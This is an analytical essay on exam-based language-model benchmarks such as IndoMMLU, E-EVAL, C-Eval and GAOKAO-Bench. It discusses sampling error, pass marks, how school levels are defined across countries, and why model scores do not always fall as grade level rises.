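The questions in a benchmark are only some of those that teachers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is:

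standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The average IndoMMLU task has about 234 questions. With that many questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. A model that would get 65% of all possible questions right should score between about 59% and 71% on roughly 19 out of 20 such tests.

GPT-3.5 scored 64.6% in civics at primary school level, a fail, and 65.2% at junior high level, a pass. The primary school score is based on 99 questions and has a standard error of 4.8 points, while the junior high score is based on 300 and has a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference of 0.6 points has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it is not evidence that the model was better at one level than the other.

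Some of the local language tasks are far smaller. IndoMMLU lists only ten junior high questions in Banjarese, a language of southern Borneo. GPT-3.5 scored 44.4% on them, apparently by answering four of nine correctly, with the tenth set aside as a solved example. One more correct answer would have raised the score by eleven points.

GPT-3.5's score in Indonesian fell by 32.4 points between primary school and university entrance. That is more than eleven times the standard error of the difference, much too large to be due to chance. The formula probably makes all these scores look a little more precise than they are, because it treats every question as independent. Exam questions often come in groups about the same text or topic, so a model may get several wrong for the same reason.

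### Two models with the same average

Scores by education level can show differences between models that an overall average does not. In E-EVAL, Baichuan2-13B, from the Chinese company Baichuan, averaged 57.8%, and ChatGLM3-6B, from Tsinghua University, averaged 57.6%, but their primary school scores were far apart.

| Model | Primary | Middle school | High school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
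| Baichuan2-13B | 69.2 | 65.1 | 49.8 | 57.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 60.0 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

Baichuan2 led by 9.2 points at primary school. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The models tied at middle school, and ChatGLM3's two-point lead at high school is small enough to be chance.

Baichuan2's large lead over ChatGLM3 at primary school almost disappears from the averages because only 537 of E-EVAL's 4,351 questions, about 12%, come from primary school, while 51% come from high school. The primary school lead adds 1.1 points to Baichuan2's advantage in the average, and ChatGLM3's small lead at high school offsets 1.0 of them. If the three levels had equal weight, Baichuan2 would lead 61.4% to 58.9%.

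For someone choosing a model to help primary school pupils, the profile is more useful than the average, but it doesn't explain the difference. Baichuan2 scored higher than ChatGLM3 in arts subjects (65.3% against 61.9%) but lower in science subjects (47.8% against 51.9%). The subjects also change between levels, so part of the apparent difference between school levels may be due to subject.

Hou and colleagues also averaged each model's results over three kinds of prompt, so the averages don't show that the leading model depended on the prompt. ChatGLM3 led by 59.8% to 56.1% with no solved examples. Baichuan2 led by 60.9% to 59.2% with five examples that gave only the answers, and by 56.1% to 53.7% when the five examples also included explanations.

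### What a pass mark does to small differences

Hou and colleagues did not set a pass mark. With IndoMMLU's pass mark of 65%, Baichuan2 would pass primary and middle school but fail high school. ChatGLM3 would fail primary school but pass middle school with exactly 65.0%, a tenth of a point below Baichuan2. One more wrong answer could have made it fail middle school too.

A pass mark turns a continuous scale into two categories. If the pass mark is 65%, a score of 64.9% counts the same as 30%, and 65% counts the same as 95%. Schools accept this because they have to decide which pupils move on, and they can often offer a resit or consider a pupil's other work. Researchers describing a model rarely need to make such a decision, so they can report the score itself.

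When a model's accuracy is near the pass mark, whether it passes often depends on which questions were selected. On a task of 234 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 62% would pass about one time in six, and a model with a true accuracy of 68% would fail about as often. IndoMMLU reports thirty scores for GPT-3.5 in the nine general subjects, and sixteen of them are within two standard errors of the pass mark, so a different selection of questions could have reversed about half of the passes and fails.

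The other fourteen are much more certain, and they shift from passes to fails as the school level rises. At primary school, GPT-3.5 clearly passed six subjects and clearly failed none. At junior high, it clearly passed social science and Christian religion and clearly failed sports. At senior high, it had no clear passes and two clear fails, and at university entrance it clearly failed all three subjects.

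## How other exam benchmarks sort their questions

IndoMMLU records a school level for every question, so readers can follow GPT-3.5's Indonesian score from grade 1 to university entrance. Few other well-known exam benchmarks allow this, because some assign a level only to each subject as a whole and others take every question from the same exam.

### Levels attached to subjects

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 tasks, and 25 of the tasks have a level in their names: elementary, high school, college or professional. The rest, such as marketing and US foreign policy, have no level. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice exams and university courses. Hendrycks and colleagues used practice questions for a professional exam in the field for the professional psychology task, and their high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams.

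Labels like these let a reader compare levels only in subjects that appear at more than one level. Mathematics has elementary, high school and college tasks, but psychology has only high school and professional ones. Averaging all the tasks at each level doesn't help much, because the elementary level covers only mathematics and the professional level only accounting, law, medicine and psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues instead averaged by discipline, and GPT-3 scored 50.4% in the social sciences and 36.7% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

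GPT-3 also made mistakes in elementary mathematics that a pupil who knew the rules would probably not make. It could explain the usual mnemonic for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten weakest tasks were in subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. For GPT-3, a question's subject was probably a better guide to its difficulty than the level in the task's name.

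CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark in the style of MMLU, has 67 subjects from elementary to professional level, according to *C-MMLU*, a page in the documentation of the model-testing toolkit EvalScope. One elementary subject is common sense, which covers heatstroke, fire, diet and first aid. "Elementary" here describes what a young child ought to know, whether or not it has appeared in a primary school exam. A reader can compare a model's scores on two CMMLU subjects, but the level labels may not follow the Chinese curriculum.

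The levels in C-Eval, another Chinese benchmark, are more systematic. In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues collected 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects and assigned each subject to one of four levels. Middle school has 1,409 questions, high school 1,594, college 6,249 and professional exams 4,696. There is no primary school level, and more than three-quarters of the questions are at college or professional level. The overall score weights every subject equally, so the 15 middle and high school subjects make up 29% of it.

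In C-Eval, middle and high school share seven subjects, from mathematics to politics, so the two levels are fairly easy to compare. High school also has Chinese, which Huang and colleagues left out of middle school because the exam there is mostly writing, with few multiple-choice questions. They left English out of both levels.

C-Eval calls its four levels "difficulty levels", but its harder subset, C-Eval Hard, includes no subjects from the top level, the professional exams. Its eight subjects are all in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with three from high school and five from college. GPT-4 scored 53.3% on C-Eval Hard and 66.4% on C-Eval as a whole. C-Eval reports its main results by topic, so a reader who wants scores by level has to calculate them from the scores for individual subjects.

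*FoundaBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a score for each subject at each school stage. It has 3,354 Chinese questions, about 70% on school subjects and the rest on common sense. Most combinations of subject and stage have roughly 100 questions. GPT-4 scored 54% in middle school chemistry and 17% in high school chemistry, a gap about six times its standard error.

The 17% looks worse than guessing because Li and colleagues used a stricter scoring method for these results. They asked each question several times with the options in a different order, and a model had to choose the right answer every time. Someone guessing blindly on four versions of a four-option question would have a 1 in 256 chance of success. The method removes most lucky guesses, but it also makes the scores hard to compare with the pass mark of 60, which Li and colleagues took from school exams, where pupils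 answer each question once.

FoundaBench's labels are also less certain than those on real exam papers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write hundreds of the questions, including some on school subjects, from course outlines and example questions. People checked them, but no school had ever given them to pupils of the stated age.

### What "high school" means in different countries

MMLU and C-Eval both label some questions "high school", but the questions come from different school systems. MMLU's high school psychology questions resemble those on Advanced Placement exams, which can count towards college credit, so a model that does well on them may have shown knowledge that another country would teach at university.

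The number of years in each school stage also differs between countries. *ArabicMMLU* (Koto, Li et al., 2024) contains 14,575 multiple-choice questions in Arabic from eight countries in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. Most of these countries have six years of primary school, three of middle school and three of high school, but the United Arab Emirates has four years of each. Fifth grade is therefore part of primary school in Jordan but middle school in the Emirates, and ninth grade is part of middle school in Jordan but high school in the Emirates. This has little effect on ArabicMMLU's scores, because only 184 of its questions come from the Emirates, but it would matter in a benchmark that drew equally on both systems. Recording the grade as well as the school stage, as IndoMMLU does, would solve this problem.

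School grades are not equivalent across countries, since countries teach topics in a different order and select different pupils for the later years. In China, an exam at the end of junior high decides who goes on to an academic high school, so high school exams there are written for a selected group. In a country where nearly everyone stays at the same kind of school, exams have to suit a wider range of pupils.

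Benchmarks also differ in which subjects they include at the same level. ArabicMMLU's high school questions include Islamic studies, philosophy and Arabic, but no mathematics, which appears only at primary level. C-Eval includes mathematics in its high school questions, but not religion. If a model scored 60% on one high school set and 70% on the other, the difference could come from the language, the curriculum or the choice of subjects, and we couldn't tell which from the scores alone.

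The same problem can occur within one benchmark. GPT-4 scored lower on ArabicMMLU's high school questions (61.7%) than on its primary, middle school or university questions. Koto and colleagues suggest that the small number of university questions may have skewed the result. But there are 892 of them, so the standard error is less than two percentage points, and a small sample is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The choice of subjects seems a better explanation. High school includes physics and biology, while the university questions cover law, accounting, management, economics, political science, computer science and Islamic studies, so the two sets differ in subject as well as level.

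ArabicMMLU's scores by country need the same caution. On questions with local content, the Arabic model Jais-chat scored 69.5% for Lebanon and 33.1% for Morocco. The Lebanese questions appear to come entirely from driving tests, while the Moroccan ones seem to be mostly or entirely about law, including some from the bar exam. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how well the model knows either country.

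About a quarter of ArabicMMLU's questions have no school level. They cover driving tests, general knowledge and Arabic grammar, among other topics, and they count towards GPT-4's overall score of 72.5%. GPT-4 scored lower than that on the high school questions, which make up a third of the total, so it must have averaged about 78% on the rest.

### One entrance exam instead of several levels

A benchmark that uses a single exam doesn't have to match levels. GAOKAO-Bench, for example, uses China's university entrance exam. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, used the national papers from 2010 to 2022. These provided 1,781 questions that a program can mark and 1,030 free-response questions that need a human marker. Two teachers marked each free-response answer, and the researchers averaged their marks.

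GAOKAO-Bench then converts the results into the exam's own scale. For each subject, it multiplies the share of marks a model earned on each question type by the points that type is worth in the real exam, and adds the results. The maximum is 750 points in both the sciences and the humanities. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 447 in the sciences and 485 in the humanities, while GPT-3.5 scored 300 and 368. A Chinese parent would understand these totals much more easily than an accuracy on 2,811 questions, although the questions come from many exam papers and no candidate has sat this exact exam.

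Because all the questions come from the same exam, differences between subjects are easier to interpret. On the machine-marked questions, the same version of GPT-4 scored 93.1% in English, 53.7% in mathematics for science students and 44.4% in chemistry. But GAOKAO-Bench has no exams from earlier school years, so its scores can't show whether the weakness in chemistry begins with final-year material or with what pupils learn in their first chemistry lessons.

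Marking also costs money, so Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo as a cheaper marker and gave it the teachers' detailed marking criteria. When it marked answers from the March version of GPT-4, it awarded 440 points in the sciences, compared with the teachers' 447. In the humanities it awarded 535, fifty more than the teachers. Automatic marking was therefore good enough in the sciences in 2023, but too generous in subjects where the marker has to judge whether a paragraph makes the required point.

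A single exam also contains both easy and hard questions, so labeling a question by its exam shows its difficulty no more precisely than labeling it by school stage. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) examined how scores change with question difficulty within the exam papers. It used complete papers, including questions with images, and tested only models released before that year's exam. It found that human scores changed fairly predictably with question difficulty, while models' scores varied more on questions of similar difficulty. A model that scores 450 points may therefore have a different pattern of right and wrong answers from a student with the same total.

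AGIEval uses many exams but does not arrange them by level. Its 8,062 questions come from admission tests such as the Gaokao and the American SAT, law school admission tests, mathematics competitions, and Chinese civil service and lawyer qualification exams. For comparison with models, Zhong and colleagues also give an average and a top human score for each exam, where "top" usually means the best 1% of candidates.

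When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 95.0% in SAT mathematics, compared with 66% for the average candidate and 94% for the top candidates. On the analytical reasoning section of the American law school admission test, it scored 34.4%, compared with a human average of 56%. These comparisons are more useful than a pass mark because they show how hard each exam is for the people who prepare for it.

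The human averages are also rough. Zhong and colleagues list the same average, 56%, for all three parts of the law school test, so the figures don't show whether the average candidate also finds analytical reasoning the hardest part. SAT mathematics and SAT English likewise share an average of 66%. Zhong and colleagues estimated these figures by rescaling candidates' scores on the real exams, and the Gaokao scores include free-response questions that AGIEval leaves out.

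### Sorting by kind of thinking

Two questions for the same grade can require very different skills. One may require students to recall the formula for the area of a circle, and another may require them to work out which of two fields is larger. Education researchers have several schemes for describing this difference. The best known, Bloom's taxonomy, ranks learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new.

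*EduEval* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Bloom's taxonomy with Webb's Depth of Knowledge to sort 11,150 Chinese questions into memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics. It also divides most of these categories into primary, junior high and senior high school, so readers can check whether a model that fails at a certain level lacks the facts or cannot use them.

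GPT-4o's results show why it is useful to sort questions by skill as well as level. Its accuracy on recall rose from 72.0% at primary school to 74.9% at junior high and 81.2% at senior high. At the same three levels, it scored 58.9%, 76.6% and 58.3% on problem-solving, and 54.7%, 71.8% and 71.6% on reasoning. Averaging these three skills and understanding with equal weight gives about 67% at primary school, 76% at junior high and 73% at senior high. The average is lowest at primary school, but it doesn't show that the model was much better at understanding primary school material (82.2%) than at solving problems with it (58.9%).

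Ma and colleagues suggest that models recall senior high material better because their training data contains more advanced academic text than elementary text. This may be true, but the recall tasks also differ by level. The primary task tests formulas, the junior high task general knowledge, and the senior high task concepts. A model that recalls concepts better than formulas would show the same rise in scores, whatever its training data contained.

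Sorting by kind of thinking also needs more judgement than sorting by school level. The level is usually printed on the exam paper, but someone has to decide whether a question tests understanding or reasoning. Ma and colleagues made these decisions using education specialists, draft suggestions from AI systems and a trained classifier. Even when all three give the same label, it describes what a student has to do, and a model that saw nearly the same problem in training may recall the answer instead of reasoning it out.

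Some of EduEval's tasks are for teachers rather than pupils. In one, the model classifies what teachers and pupils are doing in a classroom conversation. When the 14 models were given no examples, GPT-4o scored highest, with only 28.2%. This task belongs to the application category, so a developer who looked only at the average for that category might think a model was bad at solving school problems when it was actually bad at analysing lessons.

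Separating recall from reasoning is still useful, because a benchmark that recorded only the school level would not show the difference in scores between them. In the common-sense part of FoundaBench, Li and colleagues found that models scored on average 28.7 points lower on reasoning questions than on memory questions. This gap is larger than the differences between school levels in most of GPT-4o's EduEval results.

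### The designs compared

The table compares the designs. "Stage" means a broad stage such as middle school, without separate grades.

| Benchmark | Levels | Language and origin | Source of questions | Format | Student results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Elementary to professional, on 25 of 57 tasks | English, mostly US | Practice exams, courses, books | Multiple choice | Estimates for some exams |
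| C-Eval | Middle school to professional, by subject | Chinese | Mostly mock exams | Multiple choice | None |
| CMMLU | Elementary to professional, by subject | Chinese | Exams and everyday topics | Multiple choice | None |
| ArabicMMLU | Primary to university, by stage | Arabic, eight countries | Public exams and tests | Multiple choice | None |
| AGIEval | None | Chinese and English | Entrance and professional exams | Multiple choice, fill-in | Average and top scores |
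| GAOKAO-Bench | University entrance only | Chinese | National papers, 2010–2022 | Mixed, with free response | None |
| FoundaBench | Primary to high school, by stage | Chinese | Exams, websites, GPT-4 | Multiple choice | None |
| EduEval | Primary to high school, by stage and kind of thinking | Chinese | Exams, lessons, specialists | Mixed | None |

None of the eight benchmarks reports the share of students who answered each question correctly. AGIEval comes closest, but its human scores are for whole exams or subjects. The levels in all these benchmarks are therefore based on decisions by exam writers or researchers.

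Most of the benchmarks on the list are Chinese, and there are other Chinese ones, such as M3KE (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which has 20,477 questions ranging from primary school to college level. IndoMMLU is unusual even among these benchmarks because it divides one language exam into separate grades.

### Translated and local questions

Researchers can test a model in another language by translating an English benchmark or collecting new questions in that language. Translation is cheaper and keeps the questions the same. If a model scores 90% on MMLU in English and 80% on a good Arabic translation, the language is the most likely reason for the gap. Scores on two separate sets of local questions can't be compared this way.

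A drawback of translating exam questions is that they are still about the country they came from. Huang and colleagues argue that even a flawless translation would be the wrong test for a model meant for use in China, because such a model should know Chinese history, culture and law. This argument is strongest for subjects such as history and civics and weaker for chemistry, although the order of topics and the style of the questions may still differ between countries.

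GPT-4 scored 80% on MMLU translated into Arabic and 72.5% on ArabicMMLU, where more than half of the questions have content specific to the Arab world. Koto and colleagues offer this local content as one possible explanation for the gap. The two tests also differ in their subjects and levels, so the 7.5-point gap doesn't measure how much local knowledge GPT-4 lacked. A fairer test would compare local and general questions in the same subject and at the same level.

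A test can use local questions but present them partly in another language. Koto and colleagues tried instructions in Arabic and in English, and answer letters from both alphabets. They used English instructions and the letters A to E for the main results because that combination worked best for the open models. This is a reasonable way to find out what the models know, but an Arabic-speaking pupil would have seen the same questions in a quite different form. The scores may therefore overstate how well the models would have done on an exam paper entirely in Arabic.

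### Professional exams as a higher level

C-Eval and MMLU place professional exams above college. IndoCareer, a similar benchmark for Indonesia that Koto released in 2024, has 8,834 multiple-choice questions from professional and vocational certification exams in healthcare, insurance and finance, creative and design work, tourism and hospitality, education and training, and law. Koto tested 27 models and found that they had particular trouble in fields that depend heavily on local rules and practice, such as insurance and finance.

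IndoCareer continues where IndoMMLU stops, in that people generally take professional exams after finishing school. But these exams don't form a further level in the way that grade 8 follows grade 7, because people specialise after school. A doctor has passed more exams than a school leaver but would probably fail the exam for tax accountants. C-Eval's professional level includes both of these professions, as well as tour guides and fire engineers, so an average score across them doesn't correspond to any one person's education.

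Professional exams also depend more on national law than most school subjects do. GPT-4 scored 31.9% and 29.8% on AGIEval's two sets of questions from the Chinese lawyer qualification exam, but 80.6% on logical reasoning in the American law school admission test. It could follow an argument well by the standards of 2023, but it didn't know enough Chinese law, or couldn't apply it. A developer can act on separate scores for each profession, whereas a single professional score at the top of a profile of scores by education level would suggest that the model needed more advanced knowledge in general.

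### Which benchmarks still separate the best models

C-Eval no longer distinguishes between the leading models. LLM Reference's *C-Eval* tracks 19 models, and the highest score listed is 92.8%, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from early 2025. That is 26 points above GPT-4's original result. The lowest score is 42.8%, so C-Eval can still be useful for comparing small or older models, whose scores still differ widely.

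GAOKAO-Bench is in much the same position, because GPT-5.6 Sol scores 90% or more, which leaves too few errors to rank the best models reliably. MMLU reached this stage earlier, with GPT-4 scoring within four points of the estimate for human experts in 2023. Some of the answers still marked wrong on MMLU are due to mistakes in its answer key. Researchers have since made a harder version, MMLU-Pro.

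Parts of AGIEval were also saturated by 2023, when GPT-4 slightly exceeded the top candidates' scores in SAT mathematics and Gaokao English. It was still far behind in others, such as Gaokao physics, where it scored 54.5% at best and the top candidates scored 94%. An average over all 20 tasks would hide these differences, so separate scores for each task are more informative for anyone still using AGIEval.

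ArabicMMLU may leave models more room to improve, since GPT-5.1's 78.09% is less than six points above GPT-4's result. Koto and colleagues had two native speakers check the answer keys for 100 random questions. On average, 96% were correct, which they treat as the highest meaningful score. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. Even 10% would account for less than half of the 22 points that GPT-5.1 lost, so most of its errors must have another cause. A breakdown by school level and subject would help to find it.

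## Whether higher school levels are harder for language models

A model's scores by school level are easiest to interpret if each level is harder than the one below it. GPT-3.5's scores mostly fell as the level rose on IndoMMLU, but they increased with level on a Chinese benchmark from the same year. Several of the strongest Chinese models of the time did better on that benchmark's middle school questions than on its primary school ones. Much of this reversal seems to come from the choice of subjects and the way researchers collected answers. Scores drop more consistently from middle school to high school.

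### Higher scores at higher levels

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on M3KE, whose questions run from primary school to college. Without solved examples, the model scored 32.8% at primary school, 40.3% at middle school, 39.5% at high school and 50.9% at college. The 18-point rise from primary school to college is too large to be chance. Every task in M3KE has at least 100 questions, so the gap would be nearly four standard errors even if primary school had only one task.

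One of the four figures may be a misprint. Liu and colleagues report an average of 43.5% for GPT-3.5 across these levels and a fifth group of miscellaneous tasks, but the printed scores average 42.4%. If a single wrong score explains the gap, it is about 5.6 points too low. Raising the primary school score by that much would bring it to 38.4%, still the lowest of the four.

The table shows GPT-3.5 and three smaller models, with no solved examples in the prompt and with five. Chance is 25%.

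| Model | Examples | Primary | Middle | High | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 32.8 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 50.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 30.8 | 56.5 | 37.3 | 51.7 |
| BELLE-7B-2M | 0 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 33.2 |
| BELLE-7B-2M | 5 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 30.6 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 5 | 8.9 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 15.5 |
| GLM-335M | 0 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
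| GLM-335M | 5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 22.3 |

How GPT-3.5's scores compare across school levels depends heavily on the prompt. Adding five examples to the prompt raised its middle school score by 16 points and lowered its high school score by two, which made middle school its best level instead of its second best. Its primary school score was the lowest with or without the examples.

The subjects also change from level to level. Liu and colleagues chose M3KE's school subjects to match China's entrance exams, and its college subjects to match the national entrance exam for master's degrees. Most of the social science questions, on subjects such as law, education and psychology, are therefore at college level. GPT-3.5 did best in the social sciences, scoring 53.8%, compared with 44.4% in the natural sciences. Its college score partly reflects its performance in law and psychology, which M3KE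 hardly tests at primary school level.

GPT-3.5's primary school score on M3KE is also surprisingly low. Hou and colleagues tested ChatGPT on E-EVAL, another set of Chinese multiple-choice questions with four options, and it scored 68.3% at primary school, 58.2% at middle school and 48.8% at high school. These scores fall as the school level rises, as a teacher would expect, and the primary school score is 35 points higher than on M3KE. The two research groups may have used different versions of the model, but such a large difference on material for the same age group suggests that at least one of the tests measured something besides primary school knowledge.

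### Scores below chance

GLM-335M, which has 335 million parameters, scored 7.5% on the primary-school questions when given no examples. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller models' low scores to inadequate knowledge, but a model that guessed a letter at random for every question should still get about a quarter of them right.

A better explanation is that these models often failed to give a letter. Liu and colleagues told every model to reply with only A, B, C or D, and note that some didn't. A model that guesses blindly and gives a readable letter in only 30% of its replies would score about 7.5%. Five solved examples nearly tripled GLM-335M's primary school score, to 20.6%. Five examples can show a model what an answer should look like, but can't teach it much of the primary school curriculum.

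Unreadable replies can make a model score higher at higher school levels even if its knowledge is the same at every level. With five examples, ChatGLM-6B scored 8.9% at primary school and 15.5% at college. Both scores are well below chance, so the rise probably means that the model gave readable answers more often at college level. Perhaps models tend to answer a simple sum with a number but a psychology question by picking one of the options. This is only a guess, and testing it would require counting the unreadable replies at each level.

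The same problem may have lowered GPT-3.5's primary school score on M3KE. But all of its scores are above chance, and giving it five examples did not improve its primary school score.

### Primary and middle school in E-EVAL

Hou and colleagues found a smaller reversal, only between primary and middle school. Seven of the 15 models they tested did better at middle school level than at primary level, including the four with the highest overall scores. All 15 did worse at high school level than at either lower level. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen-72B, scored 89.3% at primary school, 93.1% at middle school and 85.6% at high school.

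Qwen-72B scored 3.8 points higher at middle school than at primary school. That gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Most of the other models' gaps are less certain, and Baichuan2-7B's is only 0.1 points. The seven results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 461 primary school test questions. A few badly worded questions could have lowered all seven primary school scores.

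GPT-4's published scores contain an error. The main results list 81.9% at primary school, 76.8% at middle school and 70.6% at high school, with an average of 70.6%. An average can't equal the lowest of three different scores if all three count towards it. The appendix gives GPT-4's high school scores as 63.5%, 67.8% and 59.3% with the three kinds of prompt, which average 63.5%. Someone probably copied the overall average into the high school column. With the correct figure of 63.5%, GPT-4's score falls by 18 points from primary to high school.

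Hou and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a primary school question about a race. Ding Ding took 106 seconds, Qiang Qiang 1 minute 15 seconds, Ming Ming 92 seconds and Qi Qi 1 minute 50 seconds, and the pupil has to say who was fastest. The answer is Qiang Qiang, with 75 seconds. Qwen-72B, Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4.0 and Yi-34B, the three best models on E-EVAL, all chose Ming Ming. Ernie-Bot 4.0 converted the times to seconds correctly, then ordered them as 92 < 106 < 110 < 75.

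The same three models chose the right answer to a high school question that asked them to order log₀.₃ 0.4, log₃ 4 and the cube root of 4 by size. Hou and colleagues present this as a sign that the models could handle a hard comparison but not an easy one.

That contrast is less convincing given the models' working, which contains errors on both questions. In ordering the three numbers, Qwen-72B took the cube root of 4 to be 2, when it is about 1.59. Ernie-Bot 4.0 and Yi-34B both wrote that log₀.₃ 0.4 is negative, when it is about 0.76. These errors happened not to change the order, so the models still got the mark. In the race question, one mistake was enough to lose it.

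### Comparing the same subjects

E-EVAL has five subjects at primary school and nine at each of the other two levels. Only Chinese, mathematics and English appear at all three. The other primary school subjects are science and ethics. Middle school adds history, geography, physics, chemistry, biology and politics, and Qwen-72B scored between 91% and 99% in each of these six without being shown solved examples.

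Hou and colleagues publish scores by subject for five of their models, so the profiles can be recalculated with just those three subjects. The scores in the table are averages across the three kinds of prompt, with the three subjects weighted equally. For GPT-4, the table uses the corrected high school score.

| Model | All subjects: primary | Middle | High | Same three subjects: primary | Middle | High |
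|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 89.3 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Ernie-Bot 4.0 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 77.1 |
| Yi-34B | 79.6 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 55.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 60.0 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |

Across all subjects, the four Chinese models scored an average of 3.7 points higher at middle school than at primary school. On the three subjects common to both levels, the gap is only about one point, which is well within sampling error. Nearly three-quarters of the overall gap therefore comes from the subjects that middle school adds.

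Hou and colleagues conclude that a model that has mastered advanced knowledge may not have mastered the basics. The race question is one example of this. The overall scores are weaker evidence, because most of the difference between the two levels disappears when the same subjects are compared.

Comparing levels within the same subject still does not show the decline a teacher would expect. Middle school mathematics builds on primary school mathematics, so pupils should find it harder, but the four Chinese models did about equally well at both levels. Qwen-72B had a higher average in middle school mathematics (84.1%) than in primary school mathematics (77.7%), though that gap could be chance because there were only 102 primary school questions in the subject.

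High school is different. All five models scored between 8 and 17 points lower there than at middle school on the same three subjects.

How much harder a higher school level is depends on both the subject and the model. GPT-4's average in English fell only from 91.4% at primary school to 88.2% at high school, but its average in Chinese fell from 73.2% to 40.5%. Qwen-72B, trained on much more Chinese text, fell only from 89.2% to 87.1% in Chinese, but by about 20 points in mathematics.

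### The same tests from age 6 to 18

Italy's national Invalsi tests largely avoid the problem of comparing levels tested on different subjects, because pupils take them in mathematics and Italian at several points from first grade to thirteenth. Puccetti, Cassese and Esuli (2024), in *The Invalsi Benchmarks*, turned past tests into two benchmarks. They determined each model's choice by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Llama 3.1 70B did best on both benchmarks, scoring 71% in mathematics and 88% in Italian.

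On the Italian tests, every model did worse as the grade rose. These are reading tests, with texts ranging from children's stories in the early grades to essays and journal articles in the later ones. Models, like pupils, have to find information in longer and more difficult texts at higher grades, so it is not surprising that the order of difficulty is similar for both.

In mathematics, the models did best on first- and second-grade questions, but their scores changed little after that. No model's accuracy differed by as much as ten points between any two grades. Puccetti and colleagues scored the models on 400 mathematics questions, or roughly 60 per grade. With so few questions, the difference between two grades has a standard error of about nine points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed.

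The way they adapted the mathematics tests may also have reduced the differences in scores between school levels. They left out questions with images and made questions that asked for a number multiple-choice by adding wrong answers. Choosing the right number from a list is often easier than calculating it, and the advantage may be greater when the calculation is longer.

Puccetti and colleagues also tested models on Italy's mathematics Olympiad, which has one set of questions for grades 9 and 10 and another for grades 11 to 13. Llama 3.1 405B scored 46% on the first and 45% on the second. The 70B version scored 34% on both, less than half its score on the Invalsi mathematics tests, so the kind of exam affected its score far more than the age of the pupils. Olympiad questions have five options, which lowers the chance score to 20%, but this explains only a small part of the drop.

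A fair comparison of M3Exam's school stages would need the same mix of languages and images at each stage. The benchmark has 12,317 questions in nine languages, and about 23% of the questions require an image. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 struggled with non-Latin scripts and with languages that have little training text, and that models able to process images did poorly on complex images. A stage with more diagrams could therefore look harder even if the schoolwork was no more difficult.

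### Early reading in Kiswahili and English

Elementary material can be hard for a model just because of the language it concerns. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 100 models on the facts about a language that teachers use to teach young children to read. The questions include how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in the Swahili word *fedha* (one) and what the Swahili term is for the negated form of a verb (*ukanusho*).

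The questions are in English, even when they are about Kiswahili. Models are therefore less likely to fail because they misunderstood a question, but the scores probably overstate how well they would do in Kiswahili.

The leading models scored above 90% in both languages. Smaller ones did much worse, especially in Kiswahili. The two best models small enough to run on a phone or tablet were Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili, and Gemma-4 E2B, which scored 73.0% and 40.7%. Models of this size averaged 47% in English and 24% in Kiswahili, while those that run in data centres averaged 91% and 79%.

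The English and Kiswahili sets contain different questions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of language. The selection process probably narrowed the gap, because the English test lost more easy questions. Lelièvre and colleagues tried the questions on ten models and discarded those that all ten answered correctly, which removed 217 of 377 English questions but only 85 of 307 Kiswahili ones.

Changing the language of this early-grade material changed Qwen3.5 9B's score by about 40 points, more than any of the five models in the E-EVAL table lost between primary and high school. We therefore can't tell much about how hard an "elementary" question will be for a small model unless we also know its language.

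The grade assigned to each question in the benchmark is the one in which the curriculum first introduces the topic, so it doesn't measure difficulty. Lelièvre and colleagues decline to interpret scores by grade because each combination of grade and topic has few questions. Their selection process is another reason for caution, because it removed every pre-primary question from the Kiswahili set, along with all the questions that were easiest for the trial models. If easy questions are more common in the lower grades, removing them hides part of the difference in scores between grades.

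### Other explanations for the reversal

The matched subjects in E-EVAL directly test one explanation, and the solved examples in M3KE partially test another, the answer format. The Kiswahili benchmark shows that format can matter for strong models too. Lelièvre and colleagues used a program to find answer letters, but it couldn't read 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 135 answers. They had another model read those 34 answers, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 81.5%. Its score would have been 58.5% if they had counted them as wrong.

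This difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5's primary school and college scores on M3KE. It would distort a comparison of school levels only if unreadable answers were more common at some levels than at others, which researchers can check by reporting how many there were at each level.

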